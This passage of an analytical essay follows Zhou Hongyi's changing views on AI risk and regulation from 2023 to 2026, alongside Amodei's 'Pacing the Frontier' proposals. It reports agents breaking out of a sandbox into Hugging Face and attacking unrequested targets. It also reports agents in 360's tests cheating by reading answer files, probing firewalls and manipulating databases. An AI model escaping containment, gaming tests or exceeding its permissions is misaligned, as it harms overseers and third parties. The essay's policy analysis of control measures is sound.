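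The survey is also relevant to Das's theory. If Chinese developers had wanted a pause in order to catch up, the people working on large models should have supported it most. But they were more strongly opposed than the sample as a whole, with nearly 46 percent against.

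## How his position developed from mid-2023 to 2026

Two months after answering the pause letter, Zhou still argued against stopping, but he no longer said that it was too early to worry. On 31 May 2023, 360 launched a model that could interpret images, and reporters afterwards asked him about the recent alarm over AI face-swapping. 环球网's *360周鸿祎:AI的发展是必然趋势,要充分掌握大模型的核心技术* (2023) reports him saying that AI's security problems demanded attention and that 360 had set up an internal team to work on them. But he also said that people should not 因噎废食 (give up food for fear of choking), and that companies that failed to master the core technology of large models would drop out of the industry.

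On 13 June, at the launch of 360's own chatbot, he withdrew the two-year estimate. *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (Lv, 2023) reports that he called the pace of Chinese efforts to catch up with GPT-4 "beyond imagination", but neither this report nor Li's in Jiemian gives a new figure or any test results to support his new assessment. The company's shares rose about 5.5 percent that day.

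The withdrawal also weakened his answer to the letter. He had argued that it was too early to worry because China lagged behind. If China was catching up much faster than he had thought, by the same reasoning the time to worry was closer.

### A cage for models already in use

Zhou gave his first detailed advice on caution at an industry conference in Beijing in July 2023. He said that large language models were still "unreliable" and that government bodies and companies should "keep LLMs in a cage", meaning run them separately from existing business systems. Xinmei Shen reports in *large language models should be ‘kept in a cage’ during initial adoption* that he also wanted organisations to treat the technology as a "co-pilot", which assists a person who stays in charge. He warned that a model built deeply into a company's operations from the start could be hard to restrain.

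This is a limit on use, whereas the pause letter called for a limit on training. A limit on training determines which systems exist and applies only to the few developers at the frontier. Under a limit on use, developers can still build whatever they are able to, but there are restrictions on what a finished model may access, such as a payment system or a customer database. Each organisation can set its own limit and loosen it later, without a treaty or trust between countries. That suited Zhou, who wanted Chinese models to improve quickly and Chinese customers to adopt them without accidents.

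However, a cage protects only the organisation that builds it. A criminal who obtains a capable model will not keep it away from other people's systems. A customer's precautions also cannot prevent an accident in the developer's laboratory before anyone has bought the model.

### Regulation with room for mistakes

At the CPPCC session of March 2024, Zhou asked the state to regulate AI security. A year earlier he had asked it to back national projects for large models. China Daily's *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (2024) describes a proposal for China to draft security standards for large models and to evaluate them, to prevent their misuse or exploitation. Zhou warned that AI could make deepfakes more convincing for fraud and could be used as a weapon against a country's political and national security systems.

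In other interviews from the same session, which 360 reposted alongside the China Daily article, he said Chinese companies should still keep trying to catch up with the leaders in general-purpose models and also adapt models to manufacturing. He wanted China to take model security seriously early on to avoid restrictions in future international competition. This reason for safety work concerns competitiveness rather than preventing accidents, though the same standards might serve both purposes.

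In May 2025 he made a more specific proposal. At a forum in Tianjin on AI cooperation between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian political and security grouping, he recommended 以模制模, using models to control models. According to 古 (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战*, he was worried about AI agents, which can use tools and act on their own. If an attacker manipulated the model inside an agent, or the model hallucinated (produced false output), the agent could send an important e-mail by mistake or stop a production line. Zhou thought traditional defences could not cope with these risks and specialised security models should take over much of the work. 360 had already trained such a model, and government bodies, energy companies and banks were using it.

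He also asked regulators to leave enough room for innovation. He borrowed the idea of a "safe harbour" from the early internet, when the law shielded platforms from some liability for what their users posted. Under his proposal, companies that respected a basic safety line would receive some tolerance for ordinary errors inherent in the technology. Zhou said the tendency to hallucinate also gives models the imagination that makes them useful for designing drug molecules.

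The analogy is loose because the internet rule protected a platform from the consequences of other people's conduct, while an AI company would be asking for tolerance of its own product's mistakes. The pause letter had called for liability for harm caused by AI. Zhou's scheme would keep some liability but reduce it for the kind of error that developers find hardest to remove.

### New species and escaped agents in 2026

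In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Zhou repeated his old slogan almost word for word. 雷 (2026), in *周鸿祎亮相WAIC 2026*, quotes him as saying 不发展才是最大的不安全 ("not developing is the greatest insecurity") and reports that he still put development first for the AI industry. In the same remarks he called for AI that is safe, trustworthy and controllable. 证券时报's short report, *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026*, includes the call for control but not the slogan, which makes him seem more cautious. Newspapers had differed in a similar way in their coverage of him in 2023.

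He also called AI agents a "new species". In March 2023 he had used the word for future models that would become conscious. Now his reason was that agents carry out tasks by themselves instead of just answering questions, which can be observed in existing products.

A week later he commented on an accident at OpenAI. During an internal security test, the company's agents had broken out of their isolated environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 凤凰网科技's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026) reports that Zhou called the incident a watershed. He described it as a goal-driven loss of control, in which the agents had no malice but behaved in ways nobody could predict, and rejected the popular description of it as an "AI awakening". He said such attacks would become more frequent if the industry kept loosening its safety constraints.

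With this warning, he came closer to asking developers for restraint than in any of his 2023 remarks. The accident also showed the weakness of relying on cages, since the agents had escaped from one their own developer had built.

### The September call and 360's answer

By then, people inside the leading companies had revived the idea of slowing down. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI.

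On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come, for two reasons. The first was that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

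Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
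3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

The plan is milder than the 2023 letter. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only giving companies enough time to make models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. The third step comes closest to a fixed limit. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI. In November, Amodei added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement as the fourth of five.

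Three rivals endorsed the September essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk saying "Dario is right" and Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying the details still needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter. The next day, US President Donald Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win overall, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026).

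360 responded on 14 September. *三六零回应全球AI大厂呼吁“限速”* (王, 2026) reports the company's view that a speed limit can allow more time for safety work but cannot remove the risk. 360 argued that developers who build, test and certify their own products have blind spots, and that independent third parties should test those products by attacking and defending them. The company called the new consensus a window of opportunity for safety work, so it did not reject the slowdown.

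These were the words of the company and an unnamed 360 security expert. Wang attributes only one sentence to Zhou, an earlier remark that the more capable AI becomes, the more damage it can do once out of control. It would therefore be wrong to quote Zhou as calling the speed limit a useful window, although he presumably had no objection to his company's statement.

360 and Amodei disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Outside scrutiny was the first of Amodei's three steps, and 360 was mainly asking for one form of it, in which testers try to break the system. 360 also stood to earn money from such testing.

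### Accelerator and brakes

Zhou gave his own view a month later, in the TMTPost interview of 14 October. In the most quoted line, he said that people are "pressing the accelerator while calling for the brakes", referring to the large American developers. Just before that, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been competing to prove that their models are dangerous. He joked that a company that could not report a model escaping control or hacking something would be embarrassed to claim that it had reached artificial general intelligence. He also mentioned open letters and petitions without naming them, probably meaning the July statement and the September call.

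Some evidence supports the charge. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, days before its chief executive endorsed pacing, and that Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing power and preparing a stock market listing. But Berkowitz reports that Altman had put off OpenAI's own listing for the year, citing safety work. Amodei had also said openly that training would continue, so continuing to train did not by itself break his word. Nobody had defined "slow", so outsiders could hardly tell whether a company was slowing down or only saying it was.

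In the interview, Zhou doubted that the people calling for a slowdown would slow down themselves. He suspected them of wanting rules that would keep latecomers out and sanctions that would slow China's open-source models. Chinese analysts had made similar accusations in Global Times. But the interview does not show that Zhou opposed slowing down, and he also criticised Chinese commentators who dismissed the whole subject as "Star Wars 2.0", an American trick that China should ignore. He thought their view had some merit but was one-sided. He believed the Americans had exaggerated some stories, but that the danger of losing control was "not a lie" and some of the stories might come true within two or three years.

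His position was somewhere between the two camps. He took the danger seriously but distrusted the people who proposed slowing down, and he had said in July that development came first. His phrase about the accelerator also partly describes him, although he was not asking anyone to brake.

### Why he considers loss of control certain

Zhou told Liu that AI's loss of control is "certain" and unavoidable. According to the interview's introduction, he based this on four facts, but in the conversation itself he said they show only that AI has great destructive power. The four facts are that models have become agents able to operate machinery and other systems; that AI such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software vulnerabilities faster and better than people; that developers can distil a hacker's experience into an agent and copy it a thousand times; and that AI has begun to improve itself.

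His argument for certainty rests on the goals people give AI agents. He considered two familiar kinds of failure, misuse by criminals and random errors, partly manageable. He worried more about a third kind, which comes from an agent pursuing its goal. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and people give every agent a goal because it would be useless without one. He argued that a strong enough goal overrides the moral training. An agent that has to do ten things to reach its goal may find that one of them conflicts with human interests and do it anyway.

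He offered some evidence from his own company. In 360's internal tests, an agent that found the answers in another directory would go there first and cheat. 360 also tried OpenClaw, an agent program that may use almost any tool or permission to do what its user wants. Zhou said that on the company's internal network, such agents probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases.

These examples show that goal-driven agents sometimes break rules. Zhou's claim that a strong goal always defeats moral training goes further than this evidence, but he does not need such a strong claim. If each step of a task carries a 1 percent chance of a harmful shortcut, a ten-step task goes wrong about one time in ten, and a company that runs a hundred such tasks will almost certainly see a failure. In that sense loss of control is unavoidable, though better training could make it much rarer.

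Zhou also distinguished between being certain that something will go wrong and being certain of disaster. He told Liu that a mouse that escapes its owner is merely lost, while an escaped tiger is dangerous, and he did not think that today's AI would cause the gravest outcomes. How much harm agents do depends on how capable they are when they fail, which is a reason to care how fast their capabilities grow.

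### AI against AI, and who sells it

Zhou proposed the same remedy as in 2025, but in a more combative form. He argued that only another group of AIs can fight an AI that is out of control. 360 has built two systems on this principle. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) looks for vulnerabilities automatically and, according to the interview's introduction, found more than 10,000 in its first three months, including some that had been in Windows and Office for seven or eight years. Yitianzhen (仪天阵) is an automated defence system designed on the assumption that the enemy is already inside. Zhou also wanted companies to assign guards to their agents, so that people can observe an agent, halt it, and shut down its isolated environment at any time.

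360 sells security services of this kind. It launched both systems in June 2026, while Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos was causing alarm across the security industry. Zhou told Liu that 360 would not compete in foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, and had chosen agent platforms and AI security instead. In 2023, 360 was promoting its own large model and stood to gain if people believed that China urgently had to build them. By 2026, it stood to gain from the belief that agents would inevitably get out of control. Zhou's emphasis shifted with the business, though he had been warning about AI-assisted hacking since February 2023, and the Hugging Face incident occurred independently of 360's commercial interests.

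A more serious problem with the remedy is that if strong goals override moral training in every agent, a guard agent could also take harmful shortcuts to catch intruders. Designers can reduce this danger by giving the guard a narrow task and few permissions, and by keeping a person in control of the off switch. But Zhou also expects self-improving AI to exceed human understanding, which would make it hard for people to judge whether the guards were still doing their job. Building and checking such defences takes time, so his remedy would work better alongside a slowdown than in place of one.

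### The gap after three and a half years

In October 2026, Zhou told Liu that Chinese models had reached at least the threshold of the world's top tier and were good enough for programming and running agents. 观察者网 cites a similar report by the American broadcaster CNBC that Chinese start-ups had been catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic faster in recent months, which had alarmed members of Congress and people in Silicon Valley. Neither account measures the gap in months. If both are right, the trend Zhou described in June 2023 has continued.

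Zhou attributed the progress to engineering breakthroughs and to distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. He thought that the gap in algorithms was closing and that computing power was the remaining obstacle. He suggested that China use American chips for training as a stopgap and run the finished models on Chinese ones.

A smaller gap leaves American companies less time to pause before Chinese developers catch up. If American companies alone stopped for six months, and Chinese developers kept going at the leaders' normal pace, any American lead shorter than six months would disappear. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, but he also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. If the lead is shorter than that, his plan depends on widening it, through measures such as chip export controls,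 or on an agreement that includes China.

Amodei's essay also lends some support to Zhou's 2023 claim that it was too early to worry. Amodei thought a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is better than Zhou's because it does not depend on how far behind China was.

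### GPT-6 without an awakening

Zhou predicted that models between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and its public models have since reached GPT-6.2. Whether any AI system is conscious remains disputed, and there is no accepted test for it. Zhou cannot show that his prediction has come true, but it has not failed either, because GPT-7 and GPT-8 are still to come. The version numbers are also a poor measure, since OpenAI decides what to call its models.

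Zhou no longer rests his warnings on consciousness. He told Liu that people were wrong to think a machine without consciousness would not harm them, and that having a goal was enough. He mentioned a report that models can enter a state resembling extreme distress, in which their restraints fail, but he put off the philosophical question of whether they have feelings. In this respect he has moved closer to the pause letter, which was mainly about control.

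Another of his 2023 forecasts has held up better. He said at the China Development Forum that later models might upgrade themselves, and Amodei now reports that this is starting to happen across the industry. Zhou was more reserved in October, saying that nobody had a mature method for self-improvement yet. He suspected that American companies were promoting the idea partly because Chinese models were catching up.
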